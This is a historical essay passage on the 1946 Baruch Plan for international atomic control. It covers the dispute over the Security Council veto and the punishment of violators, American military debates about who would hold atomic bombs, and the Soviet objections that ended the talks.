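Baruch (1946) presented the American proposal, *The Baruch Plan*, at the Commission's first meeting. He kept most of the Acheson-Lilienthal design. The Authority would own or manage all dangerous activities, license the rest, do its own research on explosives, and distribute plants and stockpiles around the world. An unlicensed plant would still be an unmistakable danger signal. Baruch was vaguer than the consultants about who would own the mines. He spoke of bringing the ores under the Authority's "dominion" and let the form of control depend on the type of deposit.

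The main addition was punishment. Baruch wanted the treaty itself to fix penalties, as immediate and certain as possible, for five violations:

- having or using an atomic bomb illegally;
- illegally holding or separating material fit for a bomb;
- seizing a plant or other property that the Authority owned or had licensed;
- wilfully interfering with the Authority's work;
- setting up or running a dangerous project without a licence, or in breach of one.

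A government could commit most of these offences long before it had a bomb, so Baruch was making crimes of what the consultants had treated as danger signals. But he did not grade the offences by seriousness, and a government that turned away the Authority's engineers would be a violator just as one that hid a bomb would. He called the penalties "condign punishments", meaning that they should fit the offence, and said they could be as severe as "the nations may wish".

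He also suggested that the UN could hold individuals responsible on the principles of the Nuremberg trial, where an Allied tribunal was then judging German leaders. This would threaten the officials who ordered a violation rather than a whole population. But the Allies could try those leaders only because they had already defeated and occupied Germany. The ministers of a country that had seized a plant and still had its army would be out of reach. Trials could therefore not replace a war, though the prospect of being tried might make some officials hesitate.

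Baruch then turned to the veto, by which any permanent member could block enforcement action against itself. He was concerned with it "only as it affects this particular problem", and did not ask for any change in how the Council handled other disputes. On atomic energy, he said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". He did not specify in the speech what majority should decide instead, although Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes his proposal as simple majority rule. Under the Council's usual threshold, seven of its eleven members would have had to agree.

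In July the American delegation said in a memorandum that the Security Council would decide how to respond to the five violations. It argued that its proposal did not damage the principle of great-power unanimity, since each country would be free to accept or refuse the treaty. It also suggested that the treaty might widen the meaning of "armed attack" in Article 51 of the Charter, on self-defence, to cover certain preparations for an atomic attack. Countries might then lawfully act against a violator before it used a bomb, without a Council vote.

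Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had, and ensure that the Authority had full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy, but only once governments had agreed on an adequate system of control, the system was working, and the punishments were in place. Like Acheson's committee, Baruch set no date for ending bomb production, but he made ending it conditional on agreement about punishment, so a government that rejected his terms on the veto could not expect American disarmament. According to Wu, during the negotiations the United States never gave a more specific time than its promise to destroy its bombs when effective safeguards existed.

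In another passage he went further, arguing that a country giving up a "winning weapon" needed a guarantee against biological weapons and gas as well, and perhaps against war itself. No treaty on atomic energy could have provided such a guarantee. The passage probably reflects the wider disarmament plan that Byrnes had refused him, but a suspicious listener could take it as a condition that the United States would never consider met.

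### The argument from time

Baruch told the Commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate." He said another country might then need several years to make a bomb from nothing. Once the basic knowledge had spread and the Authority had plants in several countries, a government that seized one might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. He presumed that no country would start a war with only one bomb.

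The consultants had given a similar figure, "a year or more", but for enough bombs to influence a war, while Baruch's 12 months was for a single bomb. His estimate was therefore not necessarily more pessimistic than theirs. They differed more over secret preparation. The April statement by the bomb project's scientists supports Baruch on this point, because it estimated that a government that already had a plant to undo denaturing would need only some months for significant production.

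Baruch concluded from these estimates that the Council would have no time for a long discussion of what to do. Discussion is only one part of a response, so the table lists the steps that the Charter and the treaty would have required after a plant seizure.

| Step | Who would have to act | Effect of removing the veto |
|---|---|---|
| Report the seizure | The Authority's staff | None |
| Find a threat to the peace under Article 39 | At least seven Council members, on the usual threshold | The violator could not block the finding |
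| Order sanctions or force | At least seven Council members, on the usual threshold | The violator could not block the order |
| Supply troops, ships and aircraft | National governments, with no Article 43 agreements in force | None |
| Command the operation | An officer whom nobody had chosen | None |
| Retake or destroy the plant | The assembled forces, against the violator's own | None |

A two-week debate in the Council would take up about 4 per cent of a 12-month warning and about 15 per cent of a three-month warning, which would still leave some eleven weeks. Governments would then have to find the forces, agree on a commander, and either move troops within reach of the plant and fight their way to it or bomb it from the air. A ground campaign against a country as large as the Soviet Union could easily have outlasted even the 12-month warning.

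If a permanent member seizes a plant and vetoes enforcement action, the Council cannot act, however much time it has. Baruch's case against the veto would therefore be just as strong if bombs took a decade to make. Given his estimates, other countries would need forces and plans ready before the violation, but he asked for neither.

### Legal power and the means to punish

Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" but named no force, commander or budget to carry it out. He wanted the treaty to fix the penalties but did not list them. A government reading his speech could not tell whether seizing a plant would lead to a trade embargo, an invasion or an atomic attack.

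Baruch kept the consultants' strategic balance, so the states best able to carry out a Council vote to punish a violator would be those with their own plants and armies. In June 1946 American bombs were the quickest means of punishment, but the United States was to dispose of them once the system was working. After that, only conventional forces would back the system unless someone, perhaps the UN itself, kept a stock of bombs.

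Without the veto, the Council would have needed only seven votes to declare an unlicensed plant a threat to the peace, and every UN member would then have had a duty to join in sanctions. This would have made force lawful before any attack, closing part of the gap that Article 51 left. Lawful authority can also help a hesitant government persuade its parliament, and it makes it harder for a neighbour to refuse passage to troops.

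Removing the veto would not have given the Security Council any forces. The American president could supply forces without a new vote in Congress only under an Article 43 agreement, and none existed. Other governments were also free to keep their forces at home. The Council could have ordered punishment against a great power for the first time, but it would still have depended on governments volunteering forces to carry it out.

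### The American debate over the veto

Some Americans knew of the demand before Baruch spoke. On 9 June the journalist Alfred Friendly warned in the *Washington Post* that it would be an "unparalleled tragedy" if the talks failed over the veto. Vera Dean, research director of the Foreign Policy Association, thought it tactically unfortunate to raise the issue in the atomic talks. Moscow could easily see it as a back-door attempt to take away the veto, which Washington had also insisted on in 1945.

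Walter Lippmann, the country's best-known political columnist, made the fullest case against Baruch's demand on 20 June. He argued that once the Soviet Union had accepted a treaty setting out the Authority's daily powers, it could not veto their use. The veto would matter only if a great power broke the treaty outright. The only remedy then would be war, and no veto could prevent other countries from going to war. He compared the Charter to the American Constitution, which had not said what to do if a state seceded. Lippmann also objected that a majority of other countries might vote the United States into a war against its will, and he doubted that the Senate could commit a future Congress to fight. Another columnist, Samuel Grafton, dismissed the veto as a "legal gadget" and thought the real problem was the great powers' failure to agree.

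The British government had defended the veto in 1945 with the same argument about war. Baruch answered the objection in his speech, saying it would be "a deception, to which I am unwilling to lend myself", to hide from the public that punishment was central to the security system and directly raised the issue of the veto. People who heard that a treaty banned the bomb would assume that somebody could act against a country that built one.

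The *New York Times* took Baruch's side on 21 June, arguing that the control agency needed authority beyond any veto to protect the world from an atomic ambush. Most American editors and commentators supported the plan as a whole, as did large majorities in opinion polls. The Hearst newspapers opposed it as an abandonment of American sovereignty. When reporters asked Truman on 20 June whether he endorsed the proposal, he replied that he did, "including all the provisions which are in it" (Truman, *The President's News Conference*, 1946), though he expected negotiation and would not say whether the American position was fixed.

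Some supporters thought the plan implied far more than a new voting rule. In *The United Nations and the Bomb*, a University of Chicago radio discussion, Finletter, Shils and Urey (1946) compared international control with doing nothing and with attacking other countries before they had the bomb. Thomas Finletter, a lawyer and former State Department official, argued that Baruch's proposals, taken in full, called for eliminating war under the rule of law and hence for a limited world government. Such a government would have had the means to enforce punishment, since governments have their own police and taxes, but Baruch had proposed neither for the UN. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, expected less. He valued the danger signals because they would give Americans time to take whatever action they saw fit, a view close to Lilienthal and Acheson's.

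The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a draft treaty on 17 June that kept the veto. If the control commission suspected a country of a violation, all the other parties would suspend atomic dealings with it while the commission investigated and reported to the Security Council. If a country used an atomic weapon without the Council's permission, every party would have to retaliate immediately under Article 51, without a vote. But a country that had secretly built bombs and not yet used them could still veto enforcement, which was the case that worried Baruch most.

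Lippmann's objection holds for the United States and the Soviet Union. Neither would have submitted to military punishment just because seven governments had voted for it, and a government prepared to fight the Soviet Union over a bomb programme would hardly have stopped because of a Soviet veto. The objection is weaker for other violators. A permanent member could use its veto to protect a small ally. The voting rule could have made a difference in such a case, because an embargo or an air raid on the ally's plant might not have led to a world war if the protector decided to stay out. The rule could also have mattered in the early months of a great power's violation, when governments unwilling to go to war might still have joined in sanctions if the Council had ordered them.

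Baruch was right that a treaty would mislead the public if a violator could block its punishments. His own proposal would also mislead the public, because it promised sure punishment without saying who would carry it out. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) reports that historians largely believe he was at most weakly committed to international control and preferred no agreement, which would leave the United States dominant in atomic weapons, to a weaker plan. That may explain why he did not try harder for a compromise. But Hancock had raised the same worry about the veto in a private note in April, more than two months before Gromyko rejected any change to it, so the demand for punishment was not simply a device to secure a refusal.

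## American discussions of who would strike a violator, January to August 1946

Baruch told the Atomic Energy Commission in June that punishment must be swift and sure, but he did not say who would inflict it. American officers and advisers had been discussing that question in private since before his appointment, and several assumed the punishment would be an atomic attack. Only the United States had atomic bombs, so their plans depended on who would hold those bombs once a treaty was in force.

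### An American trustee or a common stock

The U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff approved secret guidance on atomic control in late January 1946. They doubted that any inspection system could be completely effective, and they considered sanctions as vital as inspection. They expected the veto to stop the UN from applying sanctions. Countries other than the violator would then have to consult and act on their own, and the Chiefs accepted that this would mean the UN system had broken down.

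They proposed that all parties treat a breach of the atomic agreement as an act of war and use every effective means against the violator, even if it was a permanent member of the Security Council. This would probably mean an atomic war, and they called the idea of action against a great power "highly theoretical and controversial". They still thought the threat essential, because a government would be less likely to use atomic weapons if it expected everybody else to strike back.

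The Joint Chiefs insisted that the United States should not destroy its bombs. One way to justify keeping them was for other countries to make the United States the trustee of the weapon. Under this arrangement, no other state would make bombs, and if one tried, American atomic bombs and the forces of other UN members would destroy its plants. The Chiefs thought Moscow was unlikely to agree, but they wanted to explore the idea as an interim measure.

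The Chiefs assumed that the United States, as trustee of the bomb, would never use it except against an aggressor. *The Absolute Weapon* (Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, 1946) argued that no great power would rely on American assurances of this, especially while Washington itself decided what counted as aggression. The Yale group had circulated a restricted draft in February, and Eisenhower owned a copy. The group also argued that a state that wanted to keep its weapon secret might agree to use it on the Council's behalf but would not hand it over. They thought the Military Staff Committee could then neither plan nor direct the operation intelligently.

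The alternative was to give the bombs to the UN. Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota who had helped negotiate the Charter, proposed this publicly in November 1945. Time reported that he wanted a UN air force of five bomber and ten fighter squadrons with 25 American atomic bombs, after which making more would be illegal. The crews would be volunteers, with no more than a fifth of any squadron from one country, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Bombs for World Air Force*. That limit dealt with the main weakness of national contingents, since no government could have grounded a squadron by recalling its own men. But the plan required a Charter amendment, which every permanent member would have had to ratify, and the Truman administration rejected the plan. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) attributes the rejection to doubts about how the UN would use the weapons and whether it could,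 and to the threat to the American monopoly.

The Joint Chiefs had similar doubts about a pool of bombs under the Security Council. The veto would leave no legal way to use the pool against a major aggressor, and the Council had no territory of its own to store the bombs. The Chiefs thought governments would never agree on one country as custodian, and that dividing the stock among several would give each of them "ready-made surprise weapons".

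The Yale draft also described a more radical form of sharing, in which the United States could give each of the other permanent members of the Security Council a few bombs. These would be too few to destroy the major American cities but enough to assure the world that Washington would not settle disputes by atomic threats. The scholars added that American opinion would not allow the government to propose this. The arrangement would also have relied on deterrence between armed rivals, with no international punishment of a violator.

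### The advice that reached Baruch too late

In a paper that Eisenhower circulated early in 1946, the Army Staff saw only two acceptable outcomes, a "hard-boiled and enforceable" world agreement or atomic supremacy for the United States and its allies. According to Schnabel's summary in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (1996), an agreement would require nations to give up all rights to privacy and would need an international means of punishing offenders promptly. Without one, the United States would have to prevent any other nation from building atomic weapons, destroying that nation's capacity to do so where necessary. The Army Staff was therefore prepared for an attack on a foreign atomic plant in either case, but a treaty would make the attack lawful and perhaps bring in other countries.

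After his talk with Oppenheimer on 5 April, Hancock had doubted that Americans would go through with such an attack. He also noted Oppenheimer's view that it was important to find out what the Soviet Union had and what it planned. Both points matter to any scheme for early punishment, because the earlier the strike, the less the violator would visibly have done, and the more a president would have to ask the public to trust his intelligence services.

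By May, Baruch's staff had a rough plan for such attacks. Fred Searls, one of his advisers, described it on 21 May to General Matthew Ridgway and the other American officers assigned to the Military Staff Committee. A treaty would outlaw the use of atomic bombs, and its members would strike any offender with atomic bombs in return. They would commit to acting outside the Security Council if necessary, to get around the veto. The bombs would be stored in depots under UN control in the Azores, Cairo, Karachi, Burma and the Philippines.

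With depots in several regions, bombers could respond quickly, and losing one depot would not disarm the whole system. But the sites were all then under American or British control or influence, or belonged to Portugal, which had let both countries use bases in the Azores during the war. Soviet planners would have had good reason to see the depots as Western bomber bases under a UN flag. Searls's plan also covered only the use of a bomb, whereas Baruch's speech three weeks later demanded punishment for seizing an atomic plant or running one without a licence.

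Ridgway's group declined to comment until the Joint Chiefs had settled their own position. Baruch wrote to each of the Chiefs on 24 May. They agreed on 7 June to answer separately, but Byrnes wanted Truman's approval first. The letters reached Baruch on 18 June, four days after his speech.

The replies did not agree. Leahy, in *The Chief of Staff to the Commander in Chief*, wanted to outlaw atomic bombs except when a majority of the Security Council authorised them in retaliation for unlawful use. He realised that this meant repealing the veto on that one question. He described the punishment as "automatic and certain", although the majority could decline to authorise it. He also advised against any limit on American production until the peace treaties with the former enemies were in force and inspection had proved effective.

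Admiral Nimitz thought no individual nation should have atomic bombs, but he did not believe an agreement on joint action against violators would work. Like Hancock, he doubted that Americans were ready to commit to punishing other countries automatically. Eisenhower regarded the American bomb as a deterrent to aggression and opposed limits on the country's capacity to make or use it. He favoured a gradual approach to international control, starting with effective inspection. In Schnabel's account, the Chiefs had little part in making the policy, and only one of these three correspondents offered a procedure for ordering a strike.

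### The meeting of 22 August 1946

Baruch and his staff met the American members of the Military Staff Committee in New York on 22 August, together with Groves and several other officers. According to the State Department's *Notes of a Meeting Between the United States Delegation* (1946), Hancock admitted that the delegation had still not decided, two months after the speech, whether there should be any atomic bombs anywhere in the world. He thought an agreement would be easier without them, but he did not know how the world would then deal with a violator. Baruch said he wanted the military's help with that question.

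Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner pointed out that the United States had never definitely promised to destroy its bombs. Baruch had offered to dispose of them "pursuant to the terms of the treaty", and Turner worried that the public took this to mean destruction. A treaty could also dispose of the bombs by transferring them to someone else.

General George Kenney of the army air forces proposed that the United States keep a stockpile in trust, available to the Military Staff Committee's force when the Security Council called for it. His proposal combined the Joint Chiefs' trustee idea with the Charter's enforcement system, treating atomic bombs as a kind of American contingent. Eberstadt did not expect other nations to accept it. He thought that either countries could turn over a quota of bombs to a common pool or there could be no bombs at all. Any remaining bombs would have to be in the UN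 force's physical possession, but he thought abolition more in keeping with the UN's aims. General Charles Cabell raised the option of distributing bomb components among several powers so that none could use them alone. The Security Council would call in the parts when it needed a weapon.

The table compares these arrangements on the assumption that the veto stayed in place.

| Design | Who holds the weapon | Who could block its use | Speed | If the holder is the violator |
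|---|---|---|---|---|
| American trust (Kenney) | The United States | Any permanent member by veto; the United States also by withholding the bombs | Fast once ordered | It has the only bombs, and others get no warning |
| UN possession (Eberstadt) | A UN force | Any permanent member by veto; perhaps the country where the bombs are stored | Fast if crews and aircraft are ready | A host country or part of the force could seize finished bombs |
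| Divided parts (Cabell) | Several powers | Any permanent member by veto; any holder of an essential part | Slow, since the parts must first come together | It cannot use its own part alone, but can deny it to the others |
| No bombs (Eberstadt's alternative) | Nobody | Any permanent member, by vetoing conventional force | Slow | There is no lawful holder, but the first state to make a bomb has a monopoly |

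Cabell's scheme gave the best protection against a dishonest custodian but drew the most objections. Those present cited the veto and said that bombs kept in pieces could not be used instantly, which defeated the purpose of having them. A simple majority vote in the Council would not have removed the delay or made a reluctant government deliver its components.

A more basic problem with Eberstadt's UN force was that it did not exist. The Military Staff Committee was still trying to agree on how governments should supply ordinary troops and aircraft. Even a force with its own bombs would have needed bases, guards and transport. The group did not answer the Joint Chiefs' question about where an organisation without territory could keep them safe.

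### Reprisal and warning time

Mr Gordon of Baruch's staff called the warning period one of the more serious aspects of the matter. It would be very short while bombs existed, but considerably longer if governments destroyed them all and made possession illegal. A government that seized a finished bomb could use it almost at once, whereas one that seized an enrichment plant would still have to make the explosive.

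Turner answered that speed of reprisal would be especially important in an atomic age, and that reprisal would be much quicker and more effective if bombs remained. General Lyman Lemnitzer thought abolition would be easier to negotiate but more dangerous, since a country would have a stronger motive to get atomic bombs and use them if no international body had any. Keeping bombs would make it possible to punish a violator within days, but also to start a war that quickly. Abolishing them would leave more time to respond, though by slower means.

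The loss of atomic reprisal would have mattered less against a small state. If one seized a plant, it would have had no bombs for months, and ordinary bombers might wreck the plant in that time. Atomic bombs would have made the most difference against the Soviet Union, which was harder to reach and had a large army. But an American stockpile kept to deter the Soviet Union would also have left it without any warning of an American attack, and the treaty needed Soviet consent.

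Quick reprisal also depended on finding the plants to strike. Groves told the meeting that it would not be difficult to hide any of the Oak Ridge processes inside one of the larger American industrial plants. His claim weakens the Acheson-Lilienthal report's assumption that a government could not conceal the whole effort. If the plants were well hidden, the first clear evidence of a violation might be a finished bomb, and a force trained to destroy factories would arrive too late.

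Eberstadt suggested dealing with the dilemma in stages. The United States would first hold the bombs as trustee, a UN force would later take them over, and eventually they would be destroyed. He said that risks were unavoidable and should be balanced, and Searls fully agreed. The sequence might have made each step easier for Americans to accept. But it would have left other countries dependent on American restraint at the start, when trust was lowest, and at the end it would have removed the means of quick reprisal without replacing it.

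Hancock also worried that Americans might turn against using the bomb and continuing to make it. Groves thought a public debate unwise but was willing to discourage such opinions privately. A threat of automatic atomic punishment would have been hard to believe from a government that feared discussing it with its own voters.

### A veto over giving up the bombs

The same meeting discussed who would decide when the United States had to give up its bombs. Ridgway understood the American position to be that it would do so only after all nations had proved their good faith through every stage of setting up the Authority. Hancock replied that the United States could not be the sole judge of whether they had. He said the treaty would have to specify the precise conditions and who would certify that they had been met, and that it might well leave the decision to the Authority.

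Kenney proposed giving the job of striking a violator to the Military Staff Committee. He saw an advantage in the Committee's reporting to the Security Council, where the United States would keep its veto. Eberstadt thought it a very good suggestion, at least under certain conditions. Groves was more cautious on practical grounds. He expected the transition to take at least five years, even with overlapping stages, and he thought the Committee would have to rely on the Authority's evidence because only the Authority would understand the technical questions.

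This did not strictly contradict Baruch's public demand, which concerned a veto that protected violators, because refusing to certify a stage would not be a violation. But the effect would have been very unequal. The Soviet Union would have lost its power to block punishment, while the United States could lawfully have delayed giving up its bombs for as long as it liked. A Soviet veto at the same point would have been of little use to Moscow, since blocking the last stage would have left the bombs in American hands.

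Eberstadt wanted a similar check on the location of atomic plants, which the strategic balance depended on. He thought the Authority might have to obtain the Military Staff Committee's approval for its proposals. Kenney would have accepted the Committee's recommendations in place of its approval, and Groves wanted the Committee's power to cover mainly the large plants. Here too the officers and bankers preferred a body of five great powers, each with a veto, to an independent international agency.

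American military weakness helps explain this caution. The army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946 and had about 1.4 million left at the end of June. Wu's study for the U.S. Congress cites the view that atomic weapons became more important to American defence, and more worth protecting, as conventional forces shrank. An officer who accepted that view would want a great deal of proof before giving up the bombs, and would want his own government to judge that proof.

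Nobody at the meeting proposed a fallback in case Moscow refused. Eberstadt feared that an alternative plan would look like an atomic alliance against Russia and make the original offer seem insincere. Groves wanted the negotiations to be so patient and open that the world, and American scientists in particular, would support whatever action the United States might find necessary after a refusal. He did not specify the action. Hancock expected to need proposals on stages within three or four weeks. He was unsure whether to formally ask the Joint Chiefs about Kenney's idea, and he asked the officers to think it over.

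## The Soviet refusal and the end of the atomic talks, June 1946 to 1949

American officers were debating who should keep the bombs under a treaty when the Soviet government proposed one that would destroy them. Andrei Gromyko, by then the Soviet delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the proposal on 19 June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech. At the same meeting, Australia, Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico said they approved the American plan. In *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, Smith (1946) reported from Moscow that Soviet newspapers had printed the list of approving governments and most of Gromyko's speech, but still nothing about Baruch's proposals.

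### A ban first, controls afterwards

Gromyko introduced two resolutions. One contained a three-page treaty, the *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946). Governments that joined would promise never to use atomic weapons, to stop making and storing them, and to destroy all they had, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Within six months they would have to pass laws with severe penalties for violations, which the draft classed as a most serious international crime against humanity. Gromyko restated these terms two years later at the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). In the other resolution, according to Wu, he proposed two committees, one on exchanging scientific information and one on ways of ensuring compliance, including sanctions. He set no deadline for controls.

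Under Gromyko's timetable, the United States would have had to give up its bombs within three months, before any inspector had visited a Soviet plant and perhaps before governments had agreed to inspections.

The penal laws would have made each government responsible for punishing people under its own jurisdiction. They could deal with an official who sold uranium illegally, but a secret bomb programme would normally be government policy, and a government would hardly prosecute its own ministers for carrying it out. According to an annex to the UN Atomic Energy Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), the Soviet delegate suggested in July that the control body might not need any power to impose sanctions for violations by states, because the Security Council could take whatever coercive measures were necessary. Any of the five permanent members, including the Soviet Union, could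 have vetoed those measures.

Gromyko defended the order of his steps on principle. In a July 1946 press report kept by Papers Past, he asked why nations should stockpile atomic weapons if they all agreed that atomic energy should only benefit mankind. He told the Security Council in 1948 that governments had to decide what they were controlling before they set up controls. As for the danger that a state might break the ban, he said any treaty carried the same risk.

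Unlike a government that secretly breaks a trade agreement, one that secretly breaks an atomic agreement could acquire the means to destroy a city. The Otago Daily Times' *Soviet's Proposal* (1946) reported the criticism that an earlier prohibition had not prevented the build-up of great stocks of weapons before and during the war. The historian Joseph Nogee, quoted by Wu, thought Gromyko had offered a few principles rather than a plan, and that Soviet statements on the form of control were deliberately vague.

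### Soviet objections and American replies

On 24 July Gromyko told the Commission's main negotiating committee that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals "either as a whole or in their separate parts". He and his allies developed their reasons over the next three years.

The Soviets objected most consistently to losing the veto. Gromyko argued that the Security Council could work only if the great powers were unanimous, and that an exception for atomic violations would contradict the Charter. The Americans answered that nobody would force a state to join the treaty, and that a government that had freely accepted the penalties should not be able to cancel them after breaking its word. Baruch added in December that only a would-be violator would want a veto, an argument Gromyko called "light-minded". The American reply met the legal objection reasonably well, since a state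 can consent to limits on its own rights. It did not address the political objection that Moscow would have had to consent before knowing how other governments would use their votes.

The second complaint, about those votes, came from Vladimír Clementis, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, at the UN General Assembly's *Two Hundred and Fifty-Fourth Plenary Meeting* (1949). He argued that an American-dominated majority would inevitably govern the proposed agency and could hold back technical progress in the Soviet Union and its allies. Earlier in the meeting, John Hickerson, the American delegate, had said that the agency would treat all countries alike and that all would share its benefits on fair terms. But identical rules give little protection to a state that is always outvoted on how to apply them. In the Atomic Energy Commission of 1946, the Soviet Union could usually count on the support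 of only one other member, Poland.

International ownership raised a related fear. In 1948 Gromyko described the Baruch plan as a kind of world trust that American financial and industrial monopolies would run as they liked. The Soviet government planned its whole economy, so letting outsiders decide the location and size of its power stations was a serious matter. The problem was worse because the agency had to spread plants evenly to keep a strategic balance, and would sometimes have to refuse a country that wanted more.

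The United States made some concessions here. In the 1946 report, the UN Atomic Energy Commission decided that the agency need not own mines or ores still in the ground and recommended that it interfere as little as necessary with national economic plans. The Americans would not compromise on plants that made fissile material. When Andrei Vyshinsky, the chief Soviet delegate in 1949, announced that his country was using atomic explosives to blow up mountains, Hickerson pointed out that the same explosives could destroy cities at any time. International management was therefore the only way to be certain that governments were not secretly setting material aside.

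Finally, the Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its monopoly during the transition. Gromyko complained in 1948 that Baruch had worked out a detailed programme for controlling raw materials but had given no date for controlling the plants that made nuclear fuel. Whenever Soviet delegates asked for a date, the Americans replied that the stages were a separate question to be discussed later. According to OSTI, the United States saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe while its own army was shrinking, and would not surrender its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

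The Americans formally answered that an international body would decide when each stage had ended. The first report gave this task to the Atomic Energy Commission, which decided by simple majority, without a veto. Hickerson promised in 1949 that fuel would leave American and Soviet weapons "at exactly the same moment". Gromyko's complaint was still accurate, because neither the Commission nor Washington had said when that moment would come. It was also selective, since his own timetable was precise about American bombs but did not mention Soviet inspection.

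### What the other governments wanted

Australia, France, Canada and Britain all eventually voted for Baruch's terms, but they had different ideas about the veto. Herbert Evatt, the Australian foreign minister and the Commission's first chairman, publicly endorsed Baruch's statement on the veto but interpreted it narrowly. He did not think Baruch was asking to change how the Security Council voted on sanctions, and noted that any such change to the Charter would require the consent of all five permanent members.

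In a paper of July 1946, Evatt proposed a treaty to give the daily work of control to an agency outside the Council, with its own executive powers and no veto for any member. If the Council ran the system, each permanent member could exempt itself or a friendly state from any control. Evatt also doubted that the Charter allowed the Council to do this work, because the Council could use its coercive powers only in response to a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. If the agency's controls failed and such a situation arose, the injured state could turn to the Council.

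This would have protected inspections from obstruction, and Gromyko later accepted that part. But the final step, using force against a great power, would still have gone to a body where that power could block it. Evatt's solution was probably the closest thing to a compromise that anyone offered in 1946, because it set aside the one question on which Baruch and Gromyko could not both get what they wanted.

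The French delegation moved further toward the Soviet position. It wanted a special control agency to report violations to the Security Council and advise it on technical matters, while only the Council could take decisions on peace and security. The French paper did not mention the veto, which would have stayed in force under that arrangement.

The American delegation also looked for a way round the problem. The Spectator's *The Atom and the Veto* (1946) described the delegation's July proposals as a chance for the Russians to cooperate without giving up the veto.

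Canada tried to turn the talks to technical questions. After Gromyko's speech of 24 July, the negotiating committee had asked scientists from all twelve delegations whether effective control was possible. They reported unanimously in September that they found no scientific reason to think it impossible, though the Soviet member called most of their conclusions hypothetical because the available information was incomplete. On 8 October the committee adopted a Canadian resolution to study, stage by stage, what safeguards the production of atomic energy would need. Delegates and experts then met informally about twice a week.

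These meetings went better than the political ones, and some of their findings bore directly on enforcement. The experts concluded that detecting the secret assembly of a bomb was almost impossible, so controls had to stop governments from accumulating the fissile material for one. They gave only preliminary attention to the seizure of plants, the danger that had led Baruch to demand swift punishment, because most of the problems it raised were political.

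### What Stalin and Molotov wanted

In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes documents from Stalin's personal papers that show how the Soviet leadership followed the talks that autumn. Molotov, who was in New York for the General Assembly, cabled Stalin for approval of individual points in Soviet resolutions, and Stalin replied under the code name Druzhkov.

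The correspondence explains why Moscow began to speak favourably of inspection. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, wrote to Molotov and to Lavrentii Beria, the security chief who also ran the Soviet bomb project. He warned that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and that its position was weak because it seemed to oppose any kind of verification. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Holloway presumes that the letter and Stalin's statement were connected.

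Molotov still left control out of the four-point proposal he presented to the Assembly the next day. He condemned the Baruch plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly and warned that the other side might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". On 7 November he reported to Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting control, and suggested a fifth point calling for permanent control with special inspection bodies inside "the Security Council system". Stalin agreed two days later, asking only that the permanent atomic inspection be kept separate from the temporary inspection of general arms reductions.

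The new point was a real change in the Soviet position, but Moscow gave up little, because inspectors working within the Security Council system would leave enforcement subject to the veto. The cables are also mostly about wording and how proposals would look. In early December Stalin accepted an American draft on disarmament as a basis for negotiation, insisted on particular phrases, and advised Molotov against further additions because he expected them to fail. On 14 December the Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution with most of Molotov's wording.

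None of the cables that Holloway describes shows Stalin considering whether to give up his own bomb in return for a treaty, though they are a small selection and other documents might. But Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech, so the demand to give up the veto cannot have caused it. Holloway concludes that Stalin wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and that it made sense for him to criticise the American plan while offering a coherent alternative. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either.

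The Soviet bomb programme continued during the talks. On 16 December 1946 Gromyko cabled Moscow the text of Baruch's proposed conclusions for the Commission's report (Gromyko (1946), in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov*). Nine days later, physicists in Moscow started the first Soviet reactor. In June 1948 Gromyko urged the Security Council to ban atomic weapons before anything else. That same month, the first Soviet reactor built to produce plutonium for bombs began operating in the Urals.

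### The first report and the vote of 30 December 1946

The Atomic Energy Commission decided in November to report by the end of the year, when several of its members would change. Baruch presented his conclusions on 5 December and pressed for a vote. Gromyko said he needed more time and stopped taking part in the debate after 17 December. The drafting committee settled everything except the passages on the veto, which some delegations tried to reword to achieve the same result without using the word "veto".

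The Commission adopted the report on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) described the final debate in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. General Andrew McNaughton of Canada thought the veto clauses reflected as much agreement as was possible. Sir Alexander Cadogan of Britain regretted that the Soviet Union opposed even the principle that a violator should have no veto, and supported the report for that reason. Alexandre Parodi of France emphasized what the Commission had achieved. The Dutch delegate suggested a separate vote on the veto clauses, which would have shown how much the twelve governments agreed on, but he did not insist. Oscar Lange of Poland abstained because some passages lacked the agreement of all five great powers.

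The Commission had recommended two limits on the veto. No government could use it to obstruct the control agency's work, and no "wilful violator" could use it to escape the penalties in the treaty. Gromyko accepted the substance of the first limit. He told the Commission that control and inspection bodies should follow their own rules and decide by majority "in appropriate cases", as Molotov had already conceded in the Assembly. He rejected the second limit completely. Kihss called the veto over punishment the only major item of divergence, but this proved much too hopeful, as over the next two years the Soviet delegation also contested who should own the plants, when inspection should begin and whether there should be one treaty or several.

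Baruch and his staff resigned after the vote, saying that the regular American delegate should speak for the plan in the Security Council.

### Self-defence as a way round the veto

In the fourth recommendation of its first report, the UN Atomic Energy Commission invoked Article 51 of the Charter and reminded governments that a sufficiently serious violation could entitle them to defend themselves. The recommendation did not mention the veto, but it would have provided a way round it, because self-defence needs no prior vote. If the Soviet Union had seized an atomic plant and vetoed any punishment, the United States and its allies could have claimed a right to attack the plant anyway.

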